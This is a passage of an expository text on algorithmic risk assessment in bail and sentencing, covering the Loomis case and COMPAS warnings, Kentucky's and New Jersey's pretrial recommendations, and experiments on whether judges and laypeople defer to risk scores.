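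A score may also change how much weight people give to risk when they make a decision, as Green and Chen (2021) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. They recruited 2,140 people online, of whom 1,040 considered pretrial release and the rest considered government loan applications. To separate beliefs about risk from the weight given to it, they asked some participants only to estimate each defendant's risk and others only to decide on release. Half of each group saw a score, shown as a percentage with no recommendation. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant to approximate the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

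Each ten-point rise in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 when participants did not see the score and by 2.39 when they did. Showing the score reduced the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, but increased it by 8.7 points for one with a perceived risk of 60%. Participants did not seem to notice the change, and those who saw scores even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not.

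Green and Chen estimate that this extra weight on risk lowered detention overall but widened the gap between Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points. They object that such a shift changes public policy without a democratic decision. Whether the shift is harmful depends partly on what gets less weight as a result. It could be an improvement at a bail hearing if judges gave less weight to irrelevant details, but it would be harder to defend at sentencing if they gave less weight to what the offender deserves.

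The method also has a weakness. People's estimates of a defendant's risk probably varied more when they had no score, and that alone would make their decisions follow the average estimate less closely. Some of the apparent change in weight could therefore come from people agreeing more about the risk.

### The *Loomis* case

In early 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offenses related to a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. They believed he had driven the car. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but admitted driving the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

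A corrections officer prepared a presentence report for the judge and attached a COMPAS assessment. Its bar chart showed Loomis as high risk for pretrial offending, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that risk scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to incarcerate someone. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use the scores in choosing a sentence.

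The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had rated him a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and record on supervision, and the risk assessment. According to *State v. Loomis* (2017), an unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, the judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. The maximum for the two offenses was seventeen and a half years in prison.

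Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about incarceration and that its charts misinformed the court. Thompson pointed out that the judge did not know whether the people with whom COMPAS compared Loomis came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge replied that he had used the scores only to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them. He denied the motion, and the case went to the Wisconsin Supreme Court.

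Loomis argued that using COMPAS at sentencing violated his right to due process in three ways:

- He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but Northpointe's trade secrets kept him from checking the scores' accuracy.
- He had a right to an individualized sentence, but COMPAS drew its conclusions from the behavior of groups.
- COMPAS improperly took his gender into account.

In July 2016, all seven justices agreed that Loomis should not get a new hearing. Justice Bradley wrote the main opinion. On accuracy, she reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, could check the 21 questions and answers about his record, and could argue that the scores were wrong. On individualization, she accepted that a sentence would raise due process problems if the score were the determining factor, but thought the score could help a judge who also considered other information.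 She found that including gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender. Loomis had not claimed a violation of equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that normally governs complaints about sex discrimination.

### The limits and the warnings

The court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS scores, within limits. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to incarcerate an offender or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determining factor in deciding whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. But a judge may treat it as one relevant factor when making that decision, diverting low-risk offenders from prison, or setting the conditions of supervision.

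These rules are hard to apply together. If a judge concludes that supervision in the community would be unsafe, the usual alternative is prison, so a high score can still count toward incarceration. Chief Justice Patience Drake Roggensack tried to clarify what judges may do with the score in her concurrence in *State v. Loomis*, writing that they may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. The distinction doesn't help much, since a judge who gives the score any weight is relying on it to some extent.

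The court also required judges to explain which factors other than COMPAS independently support the sentence. Loomis's sentence met this requirement because the judge had also cited the crime and Loomis's history. But these grounds were less independent of the score than they appeared. The COMPAS report listed 12 earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The judge was largely citing Loomis's record, then confirming it with a score based on the same record.

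The requirement also does little to prevent selective citation. Judge Cole, who decides alone and then quotes the score whenever it agrees with him, could satisfy it in every case. The trial judge described using COMPAS in a similar way, and Bradley accepted his account as evidence that he had given the score little or no weight. The trial judge may well have been right that the sentence would have been the same without it. But the participants in Green and Chen's experiment did not notice how a score affected them, which is a reason to be cautious about such assurances.

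Finally, every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now list the limits on its use, along with five cautions:

1. Northpointe has treated COMPAS as proprietary and so has not disclosed how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
2. The scores use group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
3. Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
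4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
5. Northpointe developed COMPAS to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, and did not intend it for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update this list. For example, they could remove part of the fourth caution once researchers had validated COMPAS in Wisconsin.

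### Would a judge know what to do with a warning?

Bradley believed that the cautions would help judges decide how much weight a score deserved and keep them from giving it too much. She drew on the legal scholar Cecelia Klingele, who had argued that officials are likely to misuse these tools unless they know the tools' limits. Bradley also had some reason to think that officials would depart from a score when the facts called for it. The Department of Corrections expected its staff to disagree with the instrument in about 10% of cases and encouraged them to override it. She reasoned that judges could use the same discretion. As a further safeguard, judges still had to give grounds for the sentence other than the score.

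The *Harvard Law Review* comment called the warnings "likely ineffectual". One objection is that they do not indicate how much a judge should discount a score. They refer to studies that have "raised questions" about minority offenders without naming the studies or giving their findings. According to Freeman, ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had been labeled higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

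Even with these figures, a judge would not know how to correct a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that an instrument generally cannot satisfy every measure of fairness when two groups reoffend at different rates. For example, people predicted to reoffend might do so equally often in both groups, while those who never reoffend are wrongly predicted to do so more often in one of them. The warning gives the judge no basis for choosing between lowering every Black defendant's score, which might make the predictions less accurate, and doing nothing, which would leave the unequal errors in place.

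The cautions about accuracy are also vague. In the opinion, Bradley discussed a 2010 California study in which COMPAS met the usual standard for predicting reoffending in general but not for predicting violence. The required warnings omit this finding, which a judge could use to give the violence bar less weight than the others.

Another objection is that judges cannot evaluate the tool even if the warnings make them skeptical. The justices themselves struggled to do so. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in her concurrence that the court had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She also thought the court was wrong to refuse to let Northpointe file a brief, because the court "needed all the help it could get".

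The comment's last objection is that a warning does not remove judges' other reasons to follow the scores. Legislatures and legal organizations have endorsed risk assessment, and some states require it, which implies that the tools are reliable. People also tend to give numerical evidence from experts more weight than a defendant's own story. And the score may act as an anchor, pulling a judge's own estimate toward it even when she knows it is weak evidence.

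Anchoring affects legal professionals as well as the public. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found it in judges or jurors, including one by Birte Englich and colleagues. They asked legal professionals to throw a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded, before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who threw a low number gave an average sentence of about five months, while those who threw a high number gave about eight. Unlike the dice, a risk score is relevant to the case, so a judge may find it even harder to set aside.

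### Testing the warnings

Researchers tested a *Loomis*-style warning on 225 people recruited online. Participants read descriptions of 40 real defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. A third saw only the descriptions, a third also saw the defendants' COMPAS scores, and the rest saw the descriptions and scores with the caution about minority offenders.

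Participants who saw scores without the warning were right 51.0% of the time, and those who also saw the warning were right 53.5% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants who saw no scores did about as well, at 54.2%. COMPAS alone was right 65.0% of the time. When asked how they had used the scores, participants did not mention the warning.

The experiment is weaker evidence against the warnings than it may seem, because it tested only one of the five cautions and the participants were not judges. It also compared accuracy, while the court mainly wanted to stop judges from giving scores too much weight. A warning could make people rely much less on correct and incorrect scores alike and leave their accuracy about the same.

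In a second experiment, the researchers lowered each defendant's COMPAS score by three points for one group of participants and raised it by three points for the other, within the limits of the scale. The participants then gave their own ratings of the same 40 people. Their average rating was 3.88 with the lowered scores and 5.96 with the raised ones, a gap of at least a third of the difference between the scores that the two groups saw.

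Moving toward a score can be reasonable. A person who receives an independent estimate as good as her own could sensibly move halfway toward it, and COMPAS had been more accurate than the participants in the first experiment. Worryingly, though, the participants in the second experiment followed numbers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The description of the defendant did not give them enough information or confidence to resist. Nobody in this experiment saw a warning, so it did not test whether a warning would have weakened the anchor.

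A larger study, *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021), directly tested how the warnings required by the Wisconsin court affect decisions. According to a summary by Max Planck Law, a network of research institutes, 878 Americans with jury experience considered 50 past cases and decided whether to grant bail. The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, and how confident they felt, but not their bail decisions. The warnings also did not make participants better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

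Engel and Grgić-Hlača tried to improve the warnings by rewriting them in plain language, telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were, and including more defendants who had committed violent crimes. None of these changes made much difference. Participants became less likely to follow the advice when they saw strong graphical warnings, got feedback on their answers and earned money for correct ones. However, this made matters worse, because they departed from the advice more often when it was closer to the truth.

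These participants were not judges either, and they were deciding on bail, whereas *Loomis* concerned sentencing. Judges have more training and may take an instruction from their own supreme court more seriously. Still, the study is the most direct evidence here on whether the warnings work, and it suggests that a person can read a warning, trust the score less and still make the same decision.

Some evidence suggests that professionals also use algorithms they say they distrust. In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,019 people with experience in policing or law, including lawyers and judges. When forecasting whether someone would reoffend, respondents used an algorithm's advice more than advice from their peers or an experienced judge. For sentencing, they gave an algorithm's advice about as much weight as a judge's,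 and less than advice from a prosecutor or an experienced probation officer. Yet many said they were skeptical of algorithms. The study did not test warnings, but its results suggest that making professionals more skeptical would probably not be enough to change how they use a score.

A general warning also reads the same whether the score in front of the judge is right or wrong. To decide better, she needs to know whether this score is likely to mislead her. In Reed's case, a useful note would state that he missed his hearing because he was in the hospital, and how much missing it raised his PSA scores. Court staff can calculate the increase because the PSA's scoring rules are public, but they would need Northpointe's help to do the same for COMPAS.

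## Recommendations and presumptions attached to the score

A note about Reed's hospital stay would help a judge interpret his scores. In many courts, though, the judge also receives a recommendation on what to do with him. Bail decisions in Kentucky changed considerably when the state added recommendations to risk levels that most of its judges were already using, even though the scores stayed the same.

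### Advice, presumptions and binding rules

A court can give a score more or less control over the outcome:

| Arrangement | What the judge receives | What she must do to decide otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | An estimate of risk | Nothing, since no outcome comes with the score |
| Score with advice | An estimate and a suggested action | Reject the suggestion |
| Presumption | An outcome that applies by default | Find a ground that the rule accepts |
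| Binding rule | An outcome fixed by the score | She cannot decide otherwise |

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), the economist Alex Albright notes that researchers often compare the two ends of this range. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, estimated that letting an algorithm make every bail decision could cut the jail population by 42% with no increase in crime. But judges usually keep the final say, so a court that only prints a score or recommendation on a form should not expect that result.

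The name of an arrangement does not reliably show how strongly it binds judges. In *Promoting Success*, APPR calls the release levels on its matrix "presumptive" but also describes them as guidelines. Kentucky's law made release without money bail the default for most defendants, but this presumption was not much stronger than advice, because a judge could override it by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to a pretrial officer over the phone.

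### From scores to a recommendation in New Jersey

A decision-making framework is a set of steps for getting from PSA scores to a recommendation. New Jersey uses one framework statewide. The version in New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) has twelve steps, most of which are checks for reasons to recommend against release or to increase supervision.

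Reed passes the early steps because he faces none of the listed serious charges, has no violence flag and has no score of 6. He also has only one pending case; pending charges from two separate arrests would have led to a recommendation against release. At Step 9, the officer looks up his missed-court score of 4 and new-arrest score of 4 in the matrix and finds a yellow cell marked "PML 2", or pretrial monitoring level 2, which requires one phone call and one face-to-face meeting a month. Two later steps raise the level for certain charges, but theft is not one of them, so level 2 is the final recommendation.

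Without the missed hearing, Reed would have been placed at level 1, which requires a monthly phone call and no meetings. The City of New Orleans requires two meetings and two phone calls a month for someone with his actual scores, while Calaveras County requires neither.

The recommendation can also change when the scores do not. If police had arrested Reed for carrying a handgun without a permit, both of his scores would still be 4, but Step 11 would raise him to level 3, with a call and a meeting every other week. If the weapon had been a machine gun, the recommendation would have been against release even if both scores were 1.

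The machine-gun rule comes from a 2022 New Jersey law. Grant (2022) explained to the state's judges in *Criminal Justice Reform* that pretrial staff must now recommend against release for certain gun charges. If the judge finds probable cause for the charge, this recommendation may count as prima facie evidence, meaning it can be enough to overcome the legal presumption of release. No other recommendation against release has this effect. Prosecutors must still prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be adequate.

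This arrangement is circular because staff must make the same recommendation for everyone who faces one of these charges, so the recommendation gives the judge no information about the defendant beyond the charge itself. The legislature has given the charge extra weight by requiring a recommendation based on it. The form does at least list a gun charge as the reason, so an attentive judge should not mistake the recommendation for a prediction.

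The wording of a recommendation can also cause confusion. New Jersey's original recommendation for the riskiest defendants listed both detention and release on stringent conditions. According to an opinion by the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (2017), the courts' administrative office later clarified that detention was the preferred outcome and that the conditions were for cases where the judge rejected it. By then, a trial judge who did not have this clarification had denied a prosecutor's motion to detain.

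### Kentucky adds a recommendation

Most places introduce scores and recommendations together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Kentucky used the same risk checklist from March 2011 to June 2013 but began attaching recommendations to the results on June 8, 2011. Albright used this change and data on about 131,000 cases to study the effect of the recommendations alone.

The checklist had 12 yes-or-no questions and a maximum of 24 points. Reed would get 7 points for his pending case, 2 for his missed hearing and 2 for his misdemeanor conviction, for a total of 11. He would get 3 more if the officer could not verify that he had lived in the area for a year and had a means of support. Scores up to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. The officer told the judge the level over the phone, but not the number of points. The new law also attached a recommendation to low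 and moderate levels, but not to high ones, that the defendant be released without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail. Reed would get the recommendation with 11 points but not with 14.

The legislature was trying to change what judges did. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. To match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14.

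Albright first compared the change in lenient bail among low- and moderate-risk defendants, who had the new recommendation, with the change among high-risk defendants, who did not. Subtracting one change from the other would remove the effect of anything else that made judges more lenient towards everyone in June 2011. Relative to high-risk defendants, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about half.

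Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the line, at 13 and 14 points. The two groups have similar records, but after the law took effect only those with 13 points got the recommendation. The chance of lenient bail was then 12.7 percentage points higher for those with 13 points than for those with 14. Some of this gap had other causes, because judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and people just above the line were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Those differences already existed before June 2011, and the gap then was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with 14 points who got lenient bail.

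The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some might previously have skipped, so the recommendation may not explain all of the law's effect. To estimate how often judges had skipped it, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or a rise of 30–40% in lenient bail.

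That range is probably too narrow, because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law and the calculation treats the 80% figure as exact. The study's most convincing evidence comes from defendants who were plainly low risk, with only a misdemeanor charge and no points. A judge could see this from a short phone call, so the label "low risk" gave her almost no new information. Yet this group's rate of lenient bail, initially 66%, rose by about 15 percentage points relative to that of high-risk defendants.

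Judges can also follow recommendations that rest on mistakes. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl, who looked at cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Recommendations that were too high or too low still affected the sentences judges imposed.

### Following advice because it is safe

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets a judge share the blame for a bad outcome. If she follows the legislature's recommendation to release someone and he then commits a crime, she can point to that recommendation, but if she releases him against a recommendation, she alone is responsible for the decision.

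Suppose a judge expects half the people for whom she sets money bail to stay in jail. She counts each detention as a loss of 1 and the blame for releasing someone who misbehaves as a loss of 4. In Albright's model, she isn't blamed for misconduct after setting money bail, because she was strict. Her average loss is therefore 0.5 with money bail and 4 times the chance of misconduct with lenient bail, so she sets money bail whenever that chance is above 12.5%. If a recommendation cuts the blame to 2, the threshold rises to 25%. A defendant with a 20% chance of misconduct now gets lenient bail, although the judge's estimate of his risk has not changed.

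The Kentucky results fit this explanation but do not prove it. They show that the recommendations did more than inform judges about risk, but not why. Some judges may have felt bound to respect the legislature's policy, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for an override. Albright did not measure blame directly. One could test the explanation by checking whether recommendations have more effect on judges who will soon face an election.

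If Albright is right, agreement with a recommendation is even weaker evidence of deliberation than it seemed. A judge may understand the score, disagree with it and still follow the recommendation to avoid blame. But protection from blame can also help a judge who deliberates. She might conclude that Reed should go home but hesitate because she could be blamed in the newspaper if he stole again. A recommendation to release him would let her act on her own judgment.

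A recommendation to detain, by contrast, makes release riskier for the judge's career. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained partly that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. A judge who reads "No Release Recommended" has to accept that career risk to act on facts in the defendant's favor.

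### Kentucky's release rates

Lenient bail became much more common in Kentucky after the law, but pretrial release rose only slightly. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out before trial rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but the median judge still rejected the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

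Many defendants pay money bail and go home, which helps explain the gap between bail decisions and releases. Before the law, about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants got lenient bail, but about twice as many got out. So some people who benefited from the recommendation would have left jail anyway, though perhaps later and after finding the money.

Stevenson (2018) examined more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* and found that even the small increase eroded as judges "returned to their previous habits". Missed court dates and pretrial crime increased along with releases. The law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once Stevenson accounted for differing regional trends within the state.

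The blame explanation does not easily account for this, because the recommendation should protect a judge from blame for as long as the law is in force. Judges may have felt less protected once some of the people released had committed crimes, or they may have complied at first because the law was new and people were watching. Neither study establishes the reason, but a court that measures a recommendation's effect only in the first year is likely to overestimate it.

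### Why New Jersey's results are hard to interpret

New Jersey appears to have done far better. It introduced the PSA and its framework on January 1, 2017. According to Law360's *Is Criminal Justice Reform Working in NJ*, the state's jails held more than 14,000 people in October 2012 and just over 8,000 in 2018. Filter's *Working as Intended* reported that the number of people in jail awaiting trial had fallen by 43.9% since the end of 2015.

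New Jersey Courts credit a set of "interlocking reforms" that included the framework, supervised release, a constitutional amendment that allowed judges to detain dangerous defendants without bail, and a speedy trial law. The state also nearly abolished money bail. A Kentucky judge who disliked a recommendation could set bail that the defendant could not pay, but in New Jersey a prosecutor who wants someone detained has to file a motion and prove the case for it. That could have reduced the jail population even if no judge had looked at the matrix.

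Police also made fewer arrests. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research organization MDRC with funding from Arnold Ventures, examined New Jersey's reforms as a whole. Arrests fell by 12.5%, mostly for the least serious charges, while police issued many more summonses, according to New Jersey 101.5's summary of the results, *NJ bail reform showing early signs of success, report finds*. A person with a summons goes home with a court date instead of going to jail, so no recommendation is needed to release him. The number of people who spent 10 days or more in jail fell by a third, according to Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains*, but the evaluation cannot show how much of this was due to the framework.

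The fall in the pretrial jail population also only partly matches the period when the framework was in use. A fall measured from the end of 2015 includes a full year before the framework took effect. By 2022, when the state was still using the framework, the population was only 20% below its 2015 level, according to Arnold Ventures' *The Facts on New Jersey Bail Reform*. New Jersey Courts report that the jail population grew when the pandemic halted jury trials and cases took longer. If trial delays can undo so much of the fall, something other than recommendations may have caused much of it.

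### The case for and against presumptions

Garrett and Monahan favor presumptions for low-risk people. Virginia's judges were free to reject the NVRA's advice about such people, and usually did. A presumption would require the judge to identify something about the offender that justified prison. That should make sentences in similar cases more consistent, and it would protect judges from blame better than advice does.

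A presumption of release at the bail stage would not be new in law. Gouldin (2020), in *Reforming Pretrial Decision-Making*, explains that the default under federal and state statutes is already release on a promise to return to court. Yet judges granted it less and less often over several decades while detention grew. One can read this history as evidence that judges need firmer guidance, but also that a legal default has little effect when almost any concern is enough to set it aside.

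Critics fear that presumptions will replace individual judgment. A judge who has to justify each departure may stop looking for reasons to depart, particularly in a five-minute hearing, and so miss facts the instrument leaves out, such as Reed's hospital stay. A presumption also gives more power to whoever drew the matrix. Reed would have no meetings with an officer in Calaveras County and two a month in New Orleans, and a judge bound by a presumption in either place would need a special reason to order the number used in the other.

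This objection is stronger against some presumptions than others. In the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges' overrides did more harm than good, restricting overrides might have prevented more errors than it caused. But in Dane County, a presumption in favor of the harsh recommendations would have made it harder for the judge to correct a bad policy.

### Presumptions that work only towards release

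A presumption could apply only when it favors the defendant. A low score would mean release unless the judge found a stated ground against it. A high score would create no presumption, so the judge would have to decide on detention from the facts and the law, as she would without a score.

In *Responsible Use of the PSA*, the tool's sponsors, APPR and Arnold Ventures, urge courts to replace the older decision-making frameworks with a matrix that never recommends detention or money bail. They also oppose automatic increases for serious charges, which they consider inconsistent with individual decisions and with the research behind the tool, and they advise against coloring cells orange or red. New Jersey's 2024 framework still recommends against release, raises levels for certain charges and uses both colors. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's federal guide, *Structured Decision-Making*, falls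 between these approaches, with a sample matrix that presumes detention only for violent felony charges.

A presumption of release would address much of the criticism made on behalf of defendants, since no one would be detained through a judge's reluctance to depart from a matrix's recommendation. It would also protect judges from blame for releasing defendants, which would offset some of the political pressure to detain, whereas a presumption of detention would add to that pressure. Judges would also have more time for cases in which detention is a real possibility.

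A lenient presumption for people with lower scores may harm people with high scores, if judges take the lack of a presumption for them as a hint to be strict. The evidence on this is mixed. In Kentucky, Albright found that high-risk defendants got lenient bail at nearly the same rate before and after the law that created the presumption. In Virginia, people with high scores got longer sentences after the state introduced the Nonviolent Risk Assessment (NVRA), even though it recommended nothing harsher for them. The difference may be that the NVRA gave Virginia's judges new information about risk, while most of Kentucky's judges had already been hearing the risk levels before the law. A court that introduces a score and a lenient presumption together also gives its judges new information, so people with high scores may be treated more harshly there too.

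Critics who speak for victims will not be satisfied either, because a victim also has an interest in an individual decision, and a presumption of release makes it easier for a hurried judge to overlook a specific threat. Whether the rule can meet this objection depends on the reasons it allows for departing from the presumption. If any reason is enough, judges can defeat the presumption as easily as they did in Kentucky, but if the rule allows too few, they will have to release people they have good reason to think dangerous. A sensible rule would allow judges to rely on evidence that the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness, but not on facts that it already counts. Reed's pending drug charge, for example, could not defeat the presumption by itself, because it has already added points to his score.

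Legislatures may not keep such a presumption lenient for long. Three months into New Jersey's reform, the New Jersey Attorney General (2017) asked the courts to modify the PSA and the framework, after hearing from police and prosecutors. The legislature tightened the rules for gun charges in 2022 and for car thefts in 2023, according to a timeline by New Jersey Courts. Neither change required a new finding about how well the PSA predicts. Once judges are used to giving a recommendation legal weight, officials can easily add recommendations that favor jail.

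## The order of the judge's decision

In Kentucky, a recommendation changed bail decisions even for defendants judges could already see were low risk. A court that wants its judges to have a score without relying on it could change when they see it. Usually the score is in the file from the start, so the judge reads everything else already knowing it. The judge could instead make a provisional decision without the score, then look at it and reconsider. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps like this that make people think before they see advice.

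### Deciding before seeing the score

In Reed's case, the procedure might go like this:

1. The judge reads the police account and Reed's record and hears from the lawyers, while the pretrial officer holds back the scores and the recommendation.
2. She enters a provisional decision and her own estimate of how likely Reed is to miss court.
3. The court's software locks the entry and shows her the scores.
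4. She keeps her decision or changes it, and both versions stay on file.

Withholding the score at first keeps it from anchoring the judge's estimate. Making an entry forces her to form a view of Reed's hospital stay before she learns that the PSA counted it as an ordinary missed hearing. Locking the entry keeps her from persuading herself later that she had agreed with the score all along. If the score surprises her when she sees it, she has a reason to check what she or the PSA has missed.

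The two entries would also let administrators measure influence in a single case. Suppose the judge first puts Reed's chance of missing court at 17%, then learns that about 37% of people with his score miss court, and raises her estimate to 27%. She has moved half of the way from 17% to 37%, so the score's influence on her was 0.5. A court could use such figures to see that the recommendation influences Judge Brown but not Judge Adams, who never opens the report, even though their agreement rates are identical.

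The procedure could fail in several ways. A judge who has put a decision on record may defend it instead of reconsidering. A judge in a hurry may type "release" for everyone to unlock the score. One judge told Esthappan that he went straight to the number when he was unprepared, and he might do the same. Administrators could spot a judge whose first entries never vary, but they couldn't tell whether a judge whose entries do vary had thought about them. An experienced judge may also guess the score from the nine PSA factors, which are all in the record, and a prosecutor may mention the score before the judge has entered a decision.

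### Experiments with laypeople

The most direct test comes from Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They recruited 1,156 people online to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. Each participant read profiles of 40 defendants and rated each one's likelihood from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten. Green and Chen built their own risk assessment, whose AUC of 0.66 is similar to that of the tools courts use.

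They marked each estimate with the formula 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the estimated chance and *y* is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 if he did neither. Someone who answers 30% therefore gets 0.91 if the defendant behaves and 0.51 if he doesn't. The participants worked under six conditions:

| Condition | What participants saw | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| No score | The profile only | 0.750 |
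| Score at once | The profile and the score together | 0.774 |
| Score as default | The same, with the score already filled in as the answer | Not clearly different from 0.774 |
| Predict first | The profile, then the score after a first estimate, with a chance to revise | 0.782 |
| Explanation | The profile and score, with the facts that raised or lowered the score | Not clearly different from 0.774 |
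| Feedback | The profile and score, then what the defendant actually did | 0.751 |

Predicting before seeing the score worked best, both here and in a parallel experiment in which 732 people assessed loan applications. But the improvement over seeing the score at once was tiny, and the score alone did better than any group, at 0.803. About 32% of the sampled defendants missed court or were arrested, so the best group did only about as well as a person who answered 30% every time without reading the profiles, who would have got about 0.781.

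Much of the benefit came from practice. The first estimates in the predict-first group averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw a score, although both groups had the same information about each case. The first estimates also improved over the 40 cases. Participants seem to have learned from earlier scores how to judge later defendants. Judges might learn in the same way, which would make their first views more accurate but less independent. For example, a judge who has learned to count missed hearings as the PSA does may also have learned to overlook that a defendant missed one because he was in the hospital.

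Predicting first also reduced racial bias. In an earlier experiment, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen had found that a risk score raised people's estimates more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. In the later experiment, when participants saw the score at once, their departures from it raised the estimated risk of Black defendants by 2.3 percentage points relative to white defendants. Predicting first cut this gap to 0.6 points. The improvement was even bigger on a second measure, the influence of scores that were higher than people's own estimates. That comparison is weaker, however, because Green and Chen measured influence from each person's own first estimate in the predict-first group, but from other people's average estimate for everyone else.

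Participants who predicted before seeing the score did not learn when to distrust it. They relied on it no more when it was accurate than when it was wrong, and they tended to rate the algorithm as more accurate when it had done worse on the cases they saw. To deliberate, a judge needs to be able to tell a misleading score from a sound one, and this evidence suggests that entering a first estimate doesn't give her that ability.

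Another experiment suggests that people tend to keep their first answer. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, whether each of 50 Florida defendants would commit another crime within two years. Participants answered, saw a computer's prediction and then answered again. They knew the computer was right 68% of the time.

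Participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 answers, or 7.6%. Their agreement with the computer rose from 71.7% to 77.3%, and their accuracy from 60.2% to 61.6%. About four-fifths of the disagreements remained, even though participants would have been more accurate if they had followed the computer. In follow-up experiments, participants followed the advice more often when they were paid to follow it, but not when they learned the outcome of each case or were paid for correct answers. These experiments had only about 20 people in each group, so they could have missed smaller effects.

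In the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, harsh advice, which predicted a new crime, resolved a larger share of disagreements than lenient advice did. The number of disagreements fell by 26% where the computer was harsher than the participant and by 18% where it was more lenient. The researchers conclude that lenient advice had more effect, because participants switched to predicting no new crime in 260 cases and to predicting one in 130. But participants had predicted a new crime far more often than the computer did, so there were far more answers for lenient advice to change. If judges behave the same way, they would be less likely to change a provisional decision to detain than a provisional decision to release.

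Participants whose first answer matched the computer's also ended up about a point more confident, on a scale of 1 to 7, than those whose answer did not. Some of that difference may come from easy cases, where the participant and the computer are likely to agree. Still, a judge should be careful about taking a match as confirmation, since the same pending charge and missed hearing that worried her may have raised Reed's score.

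Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the advice, so it can't show whether people would have followed the advice more if they had seen it from the start. Green and Chen made that comparison, and in their experiment any tendency to stick to the first answer was too weak to cancel the benefit of predicting first.

### Judges' first impressions

No known experiment tests this order on sitting judges. The Dane County trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed varied whether the judge received the PSA, not when. A newer randomized trial in Utah, whose data *Triage Score* uses, also varied whether a case came with the PSA's recommendation.

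Judges may differ from laypeople because they have seen hundreds of similar cases and form an impression quickly. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, who ran experiments on trial judges, proposed the intuitive-override model in 2007. In this model, a judge usually starts with a fast, intuitive answer and corrects it through slower reasoning only if something makes her stop and check. A risk score that contradicts her intuition could prompt her to check.

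*The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to interpret interviews with judges in three cities that adopted the PSA early. The study did not test the model, but some of the judges' answers fit it. Those who liked the PSA most thought it especially useful for younger and less experienced colleagues. In their own cases, they tended to see it as confirming a decision they had already reached. A score that only confirms a hunch gives the judge no reason to check that hunch.

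The model gives a reason to withhold the score until the judge has written down a provisional decision. If she sees the score first, her hunch may come from it, and then the score can't serve as a check on that hunch. But writing only "release" or "detain" on a form would record her hunch without turning it into a considered judgment. The form would do more good if she also had to write down the fact that weighs most heavily against her provisional decision, because she would have to look for one.

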